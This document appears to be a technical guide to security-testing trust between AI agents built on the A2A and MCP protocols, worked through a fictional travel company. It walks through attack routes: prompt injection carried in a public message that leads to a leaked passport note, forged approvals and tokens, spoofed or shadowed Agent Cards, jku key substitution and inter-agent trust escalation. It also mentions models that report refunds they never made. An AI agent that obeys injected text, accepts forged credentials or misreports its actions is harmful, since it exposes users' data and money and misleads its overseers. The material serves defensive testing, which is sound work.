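# Testing trust between AI agents: signature checks, token scope and third-party tools

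## Agents, signatures and access tokens explained

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a payment system or a database. Companies now run several agents, each with its own job, and let them hand work to one another and to agents and tools from other firms. At every handover, the receiving agent has to check who sent the request and whether the sender is allowed to have what it requests.

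Testing trust between agents means sending a system requests it should refuse and checking whether it does. The most important requests to test involve high-risk actions, which can cause harm or are hard to undo (such as making a payment, deleting data or running code), and restricted memory, which consists of stored conversations, task records or notes that only named agents or users may read. An unprivileged agent is one without permission for the action or data requested. It can still perform the action or read the data by exploiting a weak check on a digital signature, a credential that permits too much, or another agent that carries out any fellow agent's request.

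### A travel company and its agents

A fictional travel company has three agents of its own. The front-desk agent reads messages from the public. The billing agent can issue refunds. The records agent holds passport notes, which are the numbers, expiry dates and visa remarks that travellers send in before a trip. The company also relies on an airline's agent, which tells the front-desk agent which flights the airline has cancelled, and a third-party currency tool, which converts fares for the billing agent.

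The refund is the high-risk action here, and the passport notes are the restricted memory. Under the company's rules, the front-desk agent may check the status of a refund but may not order one, because a refund needs approval from a member of the refunds staff. Only the staff who handle a booking may read its passport notes. The front-desk agent is therefore unprivileged in both cases, and it is also the only agent that anyone on the internet can write to. The airline's agent and the currency tool have no legitimate need for either the refund or the notes.

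### How one agent calls another

The company's agents communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for finding other agents and delegating tasks to them. A call starts with the Agent Card, a JSON file (plain text arranged in named fields) that lists an agent's name, skills, address and login requirements. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets a client fetch the card from a fixed path on the agent's web domain, a catalogue, or the client's own configuration. The front-desk agent reads the billing agent's card, picks the first listed interface it supports, obtains a credential by a separate route, and sends its message over an encrypted connection.

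The message has an identifier, a role, and one or more parts, which hold text, files or structured data. The billing agent either replies directly or opens a task. A task is a record with its own ID, a state such as working, completed or rejected, and the outputs of the work, which A2A calls artifacts. The caller sees only the reply or the task record. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) attributes much of the protocol's design to the assumption that the other agent is opaque, with its tools, memory and plan hidden. So a tester who wants to know whether a refund went out has to check the billing system.

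The role field marks the direction of a message and confers no rank. Its two values are "user" and "agent", and a request from the front-desk agent to the billing agent carries "user" because the front-desk agent is the calling side. The caller's identity is in the header that carries the credential. Ordinary program code reads that header, while the language model reads the message's parts. Unless a developer has the code pass the caller's identity to the model, the model cannot check whether a text that opens with "refunds desk here" came from the refunds desk.

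The specification requires the sending call to return immediately, but Ghumare warns that by default it blocks until the task ends or pauses for input. A tester should therefore not assume that the agent has refused a request that hangs.

### How an agent calls a tool

The company's agents call tools and data sources through the open Model Context Protocol (MCP). Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a design in which the program that runs the agent keeps a separate client for each tool server. A server may run on the same machine or at a supplier's site.

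The exchange is short. Following Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the billing agent's client asks the currency server for a list of its tools and receives, for each one, a name, a description in plain language and a schema of the inputs. The model picks a tool from the list, and the client sends a call whose core looks like this:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "convert_currency",
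            "arguments": {"amount": 240, "from": "USD", "to": "EUR"}}}
```

The server returns a result, often plain text, and the client passes it to the model. The model therefore receives text from the supplier in both the tool's description and the result. A server may also attach annotations, which are hints about whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. Clients must treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server. Under this design, the model chooses which tool to call. The design recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

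Programs often use both protocols. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant's agent that bargains with suppliers' agents over A2A and reads the restaurant's own stock through MCP. The billing agent also uses both protocols, since it receives a task over A2A and does part of the work with a third-party tool.

### Where the two protocols stand

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. A2A moved on 17 August to the Agentic AI Foundation, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Anthropic had donated MCP to the same foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, the year before. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) counts more than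 150 organisations that support the protocol. It also lists production uses in finance, supply chains and mobile phones, including the link between Huawei's built-in assistant and agents in other apps.

The current revision of MCP is dated 28 July 2026. Its maintainers had planned to publish the next one in December but now aim for 30 March 2027, according to their roadmap, updated on 16 November (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

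Versions matter to a tester because old and new ones run side by side. An A2A request that does not state a version is treated as version 0.3, and the sample card in Ghumare's guide offers each of its interfaces in both 0.3 and 1.0. A billing agent built on that pattern has six combinations of interface and version, and a check on one is no evidence about the other five. MCP's July revision removed sessions, so each request is now self-contained (Model Context Protocol, 2026) and includes the client's name and version. The client fills in that name itself, so a server that grants rights based on it has not verified who the client is.

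### Four questions about every request

When a refund request reaches the billing agent, it is unclear who sent it, whether anyone has altered it, what the sender is allowed to do, and whether the request is wise.

Authentication establishes who the sender is, and authorization determines what that sender may do. A2A requires a server to authenticate every request and run an authorization check on every operation, but it leaves the authorization rules to each agent's developer. A billing agent whose developer lets every authenticated caller order refunds could still comply with the protocol. In MCP, authorization is optional, and the protocol's token rules do not cover a tool that runs as a local process, which gets its credentials from its environment.

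Sample code can also end up in production. The JavaScript server in Ghumare's guide starts with a setting named "noAuthentication", which is harmless on a developer's laptop, but a reviewer should check whether the production server still uses it.

### What a signature can show

A digital signature is a value that lets anyone with the signer's public key detect changes to a message. The signer computes it from the exact bytes of the message and a private key, then attaches it to the message. The receiver checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character has changed.

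A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed exactly these bytes. The receiver has to learn whose key it is from a source it already trusts, since an impostor can generate a key pair and sign with it. A copied message keeps its valid signature, so someone who recorded a genuine refund order last week can resend it today and have it accepted unless the receiver checks its date or remembers its number. A signature also doesn't show that the signer was allowed to send the order. If the front-desk agent signs a refund order with its own key, the billing agent should still reject it.

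A2A 1.0 lets an agent sign its Agent Card but does not require it. For ordinary messages between agents, it relies on the encrypted connection, which protects a message only from one machine to the next. An agent in the middle of a chain can therefore reword a task before passing it on, and the next agent will not detect the change.

### The three parts of a signed token

An access token is a credential that an agent presents to a service to show what it has permission to do. Some access tokens are random strings that the service looks up with the issuer. Many are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs). A JWT is a set of claims, usually carried in a format for signed data called JSON Web Signature (JWS). Decoded, the front-desk agent's token for the billing agent might read as follows:

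```
header      {"alg": "ES256", "typ": "JWT", "kid": "key-1"}

payload     {"iss": "travel-company-login",
             "sub": "front-desk-agent",
             "aud": "billing-agent",
             "scope": "refund:status",
             "exp": 1796472000}

signature   64 bytes, made with the login service's private key
```

The header names the signing algorithm and the key. The payload holds the claims:

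- `iss` is the issuer, the service that made the token.
- `sub` is the subject, the agent or person about whom the token speaks. When an agent acts for a person, this claim usually names the person, and another claim names the agent.
- `aud` is the audience, the service for which the issuer made the token and which alone should accept it.
- `scope` is the list of permissions. Here it has one entry, which lets the holder ask about a refund and do nothing else.
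- `exp` is the moment of expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. This token dies at noon, Universal Time, on 5 December 2026.

Each part is sent as a string of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, with dots between the parts. Anyone who obtains the token can read its claims, because this encoding doesn't hide them.

The signature covers the header and payload together. If someone changes `refund:status` to `refund:issue`, the payload is still readable, but the signature no longer matches it. This protects the company only if the billing agent checks the signature. Reading the claims doesn't require a key, so a program that skips the check will work normally for honest callers, and the fault will show only when someone sends a forged or altered token.

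The token's signature also does not cover the task text sent with it, so a valid token can accompany a request that someone has rewritten. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. If the front-desk agent's token leaks into a log, the billing agent cannot distinguish a thief who copies it from the front-desk agent. MCP's maintainers plan to finish a remedy called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which requires a client to prove that it also holds a key tied to the token.

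### Who issues the token and who checks it

The rules for issuing such tokens come from OAuth, a family of standards for giving one program limited permission to use another. A tester needs to distinguish three OAuth roles. The authorization server issues access tokens. The client presents a token when it requests a resource. The resource server holds that resource and checks the token before acting on the request. The client's permission often comes from a resource owner, who is usually a person.

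When the front-desk agent asks the billing agent about a refund, the front-desk agent is the client, the billing agent is the resource server, and the company's login service is the authorization server. A program's role depends on the call, so if the billing agent then asks the currency tool for an exchange rate, the billing agent is the client.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how such a call runs when the currency tool protects itself this way:

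1. The billing agent sends a request without a token. The tool refuses it with status code 401 and points to a document that names the authorization servers it trusts.
2. The billing agent goes to one of those servers, names the tool it wants to use, and asks for the scope it needs. In the usual flow a person then logs in through a browser and consents.
3. The authorization server issues a token for that tool.
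4. The billing agent repeats its request with the token in a header, and includes the token in every later request too.
5. The tool checks that the token is valid, that the issuer made it for this tool, and that its scope covers the call.

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) attributes a series of reasoning errors to treating the tool's server and the authorization server as one thing. The authorization server confirms what access it granted. The tool's server, known as the resource server, must still decide whether the token is valid there and whether its own rules allow the call.

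A server returns 401 when it cannot accept a token at all, and should return 403 when it accepts the token but the token's scope is too narrow. Recording which code came back helps a tester interpret the refusal. If the front-desk agent attempts a refund and gets a 401, its credential failed, and the test does not show what the agent could have done with a valid one. Only a refusal of a valid front-desk token is evidence that the permission rule works.

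The browser step fits agents badly. MCP's maintainers acknowledge in their roadmap that the scheme assumes a person is present to consent, while the caller is increasingly an agent that acts for someone absent, or that starts sub-agents which should have narrower authority than their parent. They note that existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived credentials instead. A standard way to express an agent's own identity is still on their to-do list, so for now testers will find many improvised solutions.

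### Where a model's judgement comes in

None of these checks shows whether a request makes sense. A member of the refunds staff may be who they appear to be and have every permission, yet still ask the billing agent to repay €4,000 on a €400 ticket. OAuth can establish that a grant is valid, but, as Dissanayaka writes, "It does not tell you the agent should have wanted it." The owner consents once, and the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the owner never anticipated.

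Here a language model can help by comparing the sum with the fare, noticing that the airline never cancelled the flight, or asking a person to look. It will sometimes be wrong, and a clever message can persuade it, so it is tolerable as an additional check but dangerous to rely on alone. The model cannot establish identity or permission from the text of a request, because whoever writes the text can claim any name or approval.

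| Question | Signature | Access token | Model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sent this? | Shows which key signed; the receiver must already know whose key that is | Names a subject, but a bearer token works equally well for a thief | Cannot establish it; the text may contain any name |
| Has anyone altered it? | Yes, for the exact bytes that the signature covers | For a signed token, only the token itself and not the task beside it | May notice something odd, but cannot prove a change |
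| What may the sender do? | No bearing | Shows what the issuer granted; the receiving service adds its own rules | Cannot establish it |
| Is the request wise? | No bearing | No bearing | Can weigh it, and can be wrong |

Sound systems differ from weak ones in how they handle a reasonable request from a sender without permission. Suppose a traveller's flight was cancelled, the refund amount is correct, and the front-desk agent orders the refund for the traveller. A model that considers only whether the refund is due will tend to pay it. But the company requires the refunds staff to approve refunds first, so the billing agent must refuse.

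### From a public message to a refund or a passport note

Suppose a stranger sends the front-desk agent a forged approval that appears to be signed by the refunds staff. The front-desk agent forwards it, and the billing agent reads the word "approved" in the payload and issues the refund without verifying the signature. If signatures are properly checked, the stranger can try to obtain records instead. This time the message contains text asking for another traveller's passport note, which the front-desk agent's model reads as data but then follows as instructions, a fault known as prompt injection. If the login service gave the front-desk agent a token that opens every record, because that was simpler than working out which ones it needed, the records agent will accept the token and hand over the note. Narrowing the token's scope prevents this, but the front-desk agent can still pass the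 stranger's refund request to the billing agent as an ordinary task. If the billing agent accepts any request from inside the company without checking the sender's identity or authority (implicit trust), it will issue the refund with its own credentials, and every signature and token involved will be valid.

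## Preparing a test of trust between agents

The travel company can check whether any of those routes to a refund or a passport note is open by sending the requests itself, but most of the work comes before the first request. A careless tester can pay out real money or read a real traveller's passport number. A test can also easily run smoothly but prove nothing, because every request failed for a reason other than the one being tested.

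### Permission and an isolated copy

The tester needs written permission from someone with authority over the systems. The document should name the systems and accounts in scope, the dates, the kinds of request the tester may send, and a person who can halt the test. It should also cover what the tester should do if real personal data turns up, which is usually to stop, report it and keep no copy.

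The company cannot give this permission on behalf of the airline or the currency tool's supplier. Unless they agree to take part, the tester has to replace both with programs that imitate them. The tester can make an imitation airline agent send any message to the front-desk agent. But the imitation cannot show which requests the real airline agent would refuse, because it refuses only what it was programmed to refuse.

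The copy should run the same code, settings, model version and model instructions as the live system, but with invented data. It needs its own login service with its own signing keys, so that a leaked test token gives no access to production. It must have no route to the live payment system, and the tester should confirm this by trying to connect from inside the copy. The tester should also copy the permissions exactly as they stand. Developers setting up a test environment may give every program administrator rights to get it running, or may tidy the permissions as they copy them, and either change means the copy no longer has the original's faults.

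### The inventory of trust paths

The tester then lists every program that can send a request and every program that can receive one. The example has five parties, counting the airline's agent and the currency tool. Each could call the other four, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs. The order matters because the billing agent may accept things from the front-desk agent that the front-desk agent should not accept from it. Suppose the company's rules permit six of the 20:

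| Caller → receiver | Credential | Checked by | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front desk → billing | Token from the company's login service | Billing agent's own code | Ask for a refund's status |
| Front desk → records | Token from the company's login service | Gateway in front of the records agent | File a new passport note |
| Billing → front desk | Token from the company's login service | Front-desk agent's own code | Report that a refund has gone out |
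| Airline → front desk | Token from the company's login service | Front-desk agent's own code | Report a cancelled flight |
| Front desk → airline | Token from the airline's login service | Airline's server | Ask for a flight's status |
| Billing → currency tool | Token from the supplier's login service | Currency tool's server | Convert an amount |

If nobody can fill in the "checked by" cell for a pair, the tester already has a finding. The tester can also use the column to choose tests. For example, the records agent relies on a gateway, a program that screens requests before they reach the agent, so the tester should try to send the agent a request from inside the network that bypasses the gateway.

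Configuration files, the login service's list of clients and a few days of network traffic are better sources for this list than an architecture diagram, because they show the calls that actually happen rather than those someone planned. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns in its MCP Top 10 of "shadow" MCP servers, which developers set up for experiments without their organisation's approval, often with default credentials.

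Some paths don't look like calls. A message may wait in a queue between two agents, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that encrypting the connection doesn't protect the message there. The inventory should therefore list each queue and who can write to it. Two agents that never call each other may still share a memory store. Replies are paths too, because the currency tool's results reach the billing agent's model even though the tool may not call that agent. A full inventory would also have rows for staff, the public and the login services, which the example leaves out to keep the count small.

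### Test identities, canaries and a stand-in for the refund

Each party gets a test identity with the same rights as its live counterpart. The tester also needs a fictional refunds employee who is allowed to order refunds, and two fictional booking employees, only one of whom handles the test booking. An extra login service, which none of the agents should trust, supplies tokens from the wrong issuer.

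A canary is a harmless marked record or action whose appearance shows that someone has crossed a boundary. In this test it is a passport note for an invented traveller. The note should contain a random string that occurs nowhere else, so that a search of replies, task outputs, logs and outgoing requests finds any word-for-word leak. But a model may paraphrase or translate what it reads, so the note should also include an odd fact that a person would recognise in any wording, such as a visa remark about a six-week stay in Tuvalu. Each store and each traveller should have a different canary so that testers can trace a leak to its source.

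The note should look like ordinary data. A label such as "secret test record" might make the model more careful than it would be with a real note, and an output filter built to catch passport numbers won't flag a string in another format.

Canaries can also expose leaks between conversations. The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang, 2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has testers open several sessions, enter sensitive information in one and try to retrieve it from another. At the travel company, one invented traveller would send in a passport note and another would ask the front-desk agent about it. The tester should change the canary for every run, because a string leaked in one run can remain in a memory store and reappear in the next.

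The test sends refunds to a fake payment service that accepts the same calls as the real one and returns the same answers. The fake service moves no money and only records in a ledger the amount, the booking, the time and the identity that ordered the refund. It must replace only the payment service. If it also replaces the code that decides whether a refund may go ahead, the test skips the check it was meant to examine.

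### The test matrix

A negative test sends a request that the receiver must refuse. The 14 forbidden pairs get one each: the caller sends an ordinary request with whatever genuine credentials it holds, and the receiver must refuse it outright. The six permitted pairs need more, because there the receiver has to accept some requests and refuse others. Seven negative tests on each permitted pair add 42, so the matrix has 14 + 42 = 56 tests. For the front-desk agent's calls to the billing agent, the seven are:

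| Test | What the tester sends | What must refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| No credential | A status request without a token | Login check |
| Altered signature | The same request, with a character changed in the middle of the token's signature | Signature check |
| Wrong issuer | A token from the extra login service | Issuer check |
| Wrong audience | A genuine token made for the records agent | Audience check |
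| Missing scope | A refund order with a genuine status-only token | Permission check |
| Expired | A genuine token an hour past its expiry | Expiry check |
| Replayed | A second copy of a request that the agent has already accepted | Record of past requests |

For MCP servers such as the currency tool, Model Context Protocol makes the audience check mandatory.

Before the replay test, the company has to decide which requests may take effect only once. The tester then repeats a whole request. Reusing the access token alone is not a fault, because a client normally uses the same token many times before it expires. The count of 56 assumes that every request carries a one-time number which the receiver remembers, and that all six credentials are signed JWTs. If a pair relies on a pasted key instead, there may be no issuer or audience to falsify, and the tester should record that the check does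 not exist.

In 20 of the 56 tests, the receiver is the airline's agent or the currency tool, so the company needs the suppliers' cooperation to run them. It can run the other 36 alone. If a supplier declines, the company records that supplier's tests as "not run" rather than testing an imitation of the service, because an imitation's refusals are not evidence about the real one.

The total can also grow, because it assumes one interface and one protocol version per party. If the billing agent offers its interfaces in six combinations, as in the pattern from Ghumare's guide, the ten tests aimed at it become 60 and the whole matrix rises to 106.

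### Pass rules

The tester should write down what counts as a pass before sending anything, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result afterwards. A signature check is ordinary code that gives the same verdict on the same input under the same conditions, so it fails the test if it accepts even one forgery, no matter how many others it refuses.

A language model can respond differently to the same request, and some tests that look like tests of code depend on the model. A2A delivers every task through the same sending call, whether the text asks for a refund's status or for the refund itself. Code that checks the token on arrival may find a valid front-desk token and let the message in. If code also checks the front-desk agent's permission when the billing agent's model tries to use the payment service, the missing-scope test gives the same result every time. Otherwise, the result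 depends on how the model interprets the text, and a single refusal is weak evidence that it will refuse again.

Repeated runs give a bound. Let *p* be the chance that a particular attack succeeds in one run. The chance of no success in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that a clean series leaves reasonably open, set this equal to 5% and solve:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
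```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 runs without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3%. If the true rate were 3%, a tester would see no successes in 100 runs only about one time in 20.

A 3% chance of success per message may be far too high if the attack can trigger a refund. An attacker who can send 50 such messages has a 78% chance of at least one payout. Lowering the upper bound on the per-message chance to 0.1% takes about 3,000 test runs with no successful attack.

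The runs must also be independent. Each should start in a fresh session with the same stored memory, because a refusal the agent remembers from one run can influence the next. Repeats of the same cached reply should be counted as one run.

The bound applies only to the attack that the tester ran, against the model version and settings in the copy. A hundred clean runs of a polite request for a refund give no bound for the same request in Portuguese or for one hidden in a cancellation notice, either of which could succeed every time. An attacker will look for whatever the tester left out, rather than pick at random from the tester's list. Spreading the runs over more attacks covers more of them but weakens the evidence on each one. If 100 clean runs are split evenly among ten wordings, the bound for any single wording is about 26%.

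The rules should set in advance the number of runs and what happens after one successful attack, so that nobody keeps adding runs until the failure rate looks small. They should also define a successful attack by the ledger or the canary, because a model can report a refund it never made. If the model orders a refund and code blocks it, the system has passed, but the results should include the attempt because only the code stopped it.

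### Valid requests and logs

A billing agent that is switched off will pass all ten of its negative tests because it accepts no requests. To rule this out, the tester matches each refusal with a valid request that is as similar as possible and must succeed. If the valid request fails, the refusals matched with it don't count. One valid request for each of the six permitted sender-receiver pairs is enough to show that all five receivers are working. The tester should repeat these requests after the negative tests in case one of the tests crashed something.

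The missing-scope test needs two valid requests. First, the front-desk agent must be able to check a refund's status with its token, which shows that the token is valid. Second, the invented member of the refunds staff must be able to submit the refund order used in the test, which shows that the order is well formed. If the billing agent then refuses the same order from the front-desk agent, the likely reason is the missing permission. The canary note also needs a valid request, because its absence from everyone else's replies is meaningless unless the staff member who handles the booking can read it.

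The logs should record which check refused each request and what identity that check received, so that testers can confirm why the request failed. A refund order with a forged signature might fail because the amount was in the wrong format or because the model declined it, and in both cases the signature check may never have run.

A log entry for a failed check does not prove that the system refused anything. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes how Kagenti, a platform for running agents, handles an Agent Card that does not match the identity it should belong to. Strict mode marks the card as untrusted. Audit mode, which lets companies introduce the check gradually, logs a warning but still trusts the card for discovery. A tester who read only the log could mistake audit mode for a working defence. The log entry, the reply to the caller and the ledger or canary search should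 all be consistent with a refusal before a test counts as passed.

### What the threat catalogues ask for

Published catalogues of threats can help a tester find gaps in the matrix. Of these, Huang's guide is the closest to a set of instructions. In its chapter on authorization and control hijacking, testers send commands with spoofed credentials or altered login headers. They also give an agent a task that needs extra permissions, try to use those permissions for something unrelated, and check afterwards that the agent has lost them. This last step is a useful addition because the 56 tests check each permission at only one moment. Tests in a later chapter involve one agent impersonating another that the receiver knows, and a compromised agent exploiting the privileges of a more powerful one.

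The guide gives less detail on what would count as a result. It warns that agents can respond differently to identical inputs, but neither chapter specifies a number of runs or a pass mark. "Spoofed credentials" could mean any of several rows in the matrix, so a tester might try one and mark the whole item as done. Several of the sample prompts ask an agent to skip an approval step. If the agent declines, the tester learns something about the model, but not whether any code would have stopped the action.

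Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes inter-agent trust escalation, in which a compromised agent gives a false identity or claims permissions it lacks, and the coordinating agent does not verify the claim. The article advises builders to reject any role that an agent merely claims for itself when work changes hands. To test this, a tester can have the front-desk agent send a request that uses its own valid token but describes itself as the refunds desk. The article itself gives no test steps. It draws on a year of attacks by Microsoft's own testers on deployed systems, but its summary of their findings does not report how often this kind of escalation worked.

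Microsoft also argues that tests of the model alone will miss this fault and that testers need to follow attacks through complete tasks. The 56 tests leave a gap here because each covers only one pair of agents. The airline's agent is not allowed to call the billing agent, but it can write to the front-desk agent, which is. The tester should trace every such route to the refund or the canary note and add a test that starts from the first agent on the route. These tests need repeated runs wherever a model decides what to pass on.

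The OWASP lists are better for checking coverage than for designing tests. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes ten risks and gives a named incident for six of them. It gives none for the two risks closest to trust between agents, which are identity and privilege abuse and insecure inter-agent communication. Microsoft's summary of the list explains the communication risk as the spoofing, interception or manipulation of messages when authentication or integrity checks are weak. A tester can learn from this what to look for, but not which messages to send. The MCP Top 10 is still in beta, and its overview describes each risk only briefly. One of those risks is that temporary permissions tend to grow over time, which is a good reason to run the matrix again after a few months.

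OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard is more useful for concrete checks. It describes the agentic list as a way to raise awareness and supplies 191 testable requirements, with a wiki that suggests audit steps, tools and evidence for each. Its chapter on MCP covers a token's issuer, audience, expiry and scope, which correspond to four of the seven tests on each permitted pair. A tester still has to judge whether meeting a requirement is enough. For example, rotating agents' credentials once every ten years would satisfy the requirement that they rotate on a defined schedule.

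## Verifying the signature on an agent's published description

Every test in the matrix assumes that the front-desk agent already has the right address for the agent it calls. It takes that address from the other agent's Agent Card, which it downloads before it has any reason to trust the sender. An attacker who can replace the card can redirect the front-desk agent's requests, and the access tokens in them, to another machine. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the open-source agent framework AG2, adds that a forged card can drop a login requirement or advertise skills the real agent lacks.

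*Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who hijacks tasks by publishing a forged agent card on a malicious domain. Ghumare mentions a subtler version called shadowing, in which the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address.

An agent's owner can guard against both by signing the card, provided that clients check the signature against the right key. The signature stays with the card when it is cached, saved to disk or listed in a catalogue, whereas an encrypted connection protects the card only in transit.

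### The wording of section 8.4

In the A2A Protocol specification, MAY means an action is optional, SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons, and MUST allows none. Under section 8.4, owners MAY sign their Agent Cards, and "Clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting an Agent Card". Only clients that verify a signature MUST follow the set procedure.

A client can conform to the A2A protocol without checking signatures, so a supplier's statement that its software is A2A-compliant is not evidence that the software verifies the signatures on agent cards.

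### From card to signature

Suppose the airline publishes this card, shown here without the long strings in its signature:

```
{
  "name": "Airline agent",
  "description": "Reports cancelled flights",
  "version": "1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "https://agent.airline.example/a2a",
     "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": false, "extensions": []},
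  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    {"id": "status", "name": "Flight status",
     "description": "Looks up a flight", "tags": ["flights"]}],
  "signatures": [{"protected": "...", "signature": "..."}]
}
```

To sign the description, the airline's program first leaves out the `signatures` field, because a signature cannot cover itself. It then removes properties that hold only a default value, such as the empty `extensions` list. It keeps `"streaming": false`, because someone set that optional property explicitly, and it keeps every required field, even if it is empty.

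Next, the program puts the card into the canonical form defined in RFC 8785, a published set of rules for writing the same JSON data in exactly one way. The rules sort the property names, strip spaces and line breaks, and fix the format of numbers and text. Common Agent Runtime's *car-a2a 0.6.0*, which connects another agent system to A2A, explains why this matters: programs in Rust and Python may write the same properties in different orders, and the signature depends on the exact bytes. The canonical card is a single line, wrapped here to fit:

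```
{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},"defaultInputModes":["text/plain"],
"defaultOutputModes":["text/plain"],"description":"Reports cancelled flights",
"name":"Airline agent","skills":[{"description":"Looks up a flight",
"id":"status","name":"Flight status","tags":["flights"]}],
"supportedInterfaces":[{"protocolBinding":"JSONRPC","protocolVersion":"1.0",
"url":"https://agent.airline.example/a2a"}],"version":"1.0"}
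```

The program also writes a short header, which must name the signing algorithm and the key's ID, `kid`, and may include `jku`, an address from which clients can download the public key. The program encodes the header and the canonical card in the same way as the parts of a token, joins them with a dot, and signs the result with the airline's private key, producing a JWS. It then adds the header and signature to the card's `signatures` field.

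The front-desk agent's client reverses the process:

1. It takes a signature from the `signatures` list.
2. It finds the public key, either through `kid` and `jku` or in a store of keys that it already trusts.
3. It removes the default values and the `signatures` field from the card it received, and puts the rest into canonical form.
4. It checks the signature against that text.
5. It decides whether the holder of the key may speak for this agent.

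Section 8.4 sets out the first four steps and leaves the fifth to the client. Ghumare likewise advises developers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

Now suppose an attacker changes one character of the address, so that the letter "l" in "airline" becomes the digit "1":

```
signed      "url":"https://agent.airline.example/a2a"
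received    "url":"https://agent.air1ine.example/a2a"
```

The altered card is still valid JSON with every required field, but the client rebuilds a canonical text that the airline never signed, so the check fails. If the attacker only reorders the properties or adds spaces, the canonical text stays the same and the signature still matches.

A tester should check that the reordered card passes and that the card with the altered address fails. For the second test, the tester runs a listener at the altered address inside the isolated copy. If any request arrives there, the client has acted on the forged card, whatever its log records.

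### Cards without a signature

An attacker who cannot forge the airline's signature can delete it instead. This works against any client that accepts unsigned cards, which is why AG2's client rejects them once a developer has configured a verifier. Signing and verifying are separate settings in AG2, and both are off by default, so a company could sign all its cards while its own clients check none of them. Zeph, an open-source A2A client and server, offers three policies: ignore (the default), prefer and require.

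A client can also accept an unsigned card by mistake. If its code checks each signature in the list and reports a failure only when it finds a bad one, an empty list will pass. The tester should serve one copy of the card without the `signatures` field, another with an empty list, and a third whose signature value is an empty string. A client that requires signatures must reject all three.

Since the signature does not cover the `signatures` list, an attacker can also add a signature to it. Clients have to allow multiple signatures because an owner who is replacing a key may sign with both the old and new keys for a while. In AG2, one valid signature from a trusted key is enough. The tester should therefore alter the address, keep the airline's signature, which no longer matches, and add a valid signature from an unknown key. The client must reject this card too.

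Even the official code had faults of this kind during development. When the developer guglielmo-san proposed adding card signatures to A2A's JavaScript software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code, an automated review reported a critical bug in the verification logic and a path through the server code that skipped signing.

An agent may publish its card in several ways, so a tester should fetch the card by every available route and verify each copy. Besides the public card, A2A allows an extended card that only logged-in clients can fetch, and a server may change a card for an individual request. The tester should also check that the client verifies cards it loads from a catalogue or a saved file. AG2 does this, but a client that verifies only downloaded cards would miss a forgery in its own cache.

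### Keys that the card itself supplies

A client that fetches the public key from the URL in `jku` can accept a forged card. A forger writes a card, signs it with a new key, and sets `jku` to a website they control. The client downloads the forger's public key from that site, and the signature matches. The specification recommends fetching keys over HTTPS, but this does not prevent the attack, because the forger can obtain a valid certificate for the site.

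Ghumare describes a production verifier that fetches its key from the `jku` address. This is safe only if the client first checks that the address matches one it already holds for that agent. Zeph never uses `jku` and accepts only keys its operator has installed. According to its documentation, this is also meant to prevent server-side request forgery, in which an outsider puts an address in a card to make the client send requests to machines inside the company's network.

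To test for both faults, the tester signs a card with an unknown key and points `jku` at a server the tester controls. The client must reject the card, and the server's log should contain no request from the client. A second card should point `jku` at a listener on an internal address. A2A also permits a header that the signature does not cover, so the tester should repeat both tests with `jku` in that header.

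### Old cards with valid signatures

Suppose an airline moves its agent to a new domain and lets the old one lapse, and a stranger then registers the old domain. The old agent card still has a valid signature, but it now leads to the stranger's machine. An old card might also list a weak login method that the airline has since withdrawn.

Section 8.4 does not list an issue or expiry time among the fields of a card's signature. The card's `version` field gives the agent's version, and the section does not require clients to reject a version lower than one they have already seen. The specification does forbid clients from using expired or revoked keys, so the airline can invalidate old cards by retiring the key that signed them. This works only once clients know the key is no longer valid, and the airline has to re-sign every current card that depends on it.

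The tester should let the client fetch a card, publish a replacement with a different address, and then serve the first card again. A client that remembers the newer version may refuse the old one, so the tester should also try a client that has never seen either card. The tester should clear the cache before each run, because A2A recommends caching cards and lets servers base the cache label on the version number, so a client may keep an old card because nobody raised that number. If the client accepts the replayed card, the tester should report it even though the protocol allows it.

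*SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposed a card format that names the issuer and gives issue and expiry times. The card also contains a public key, and the agent has to prove that it holds the matching private key, so a copied card is not enough to impersonate it. The expiry time limits replay only if the card is valid for a short period, and the proposal's sample card is valid for 366 days. The proposal was a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, and it lapsed on 1 September 2026.

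### A trusted key on the wrong agent's card

The travel company trusts the airline's key only for the airline's agent. Suppose the airline signs a card that gives the billing agent's name but the airline's own address. The signature is valid, and the key is in the company's store of trusted keys. A client that doesn't also check which agent the key is trusted for will send refund queries to the airline.

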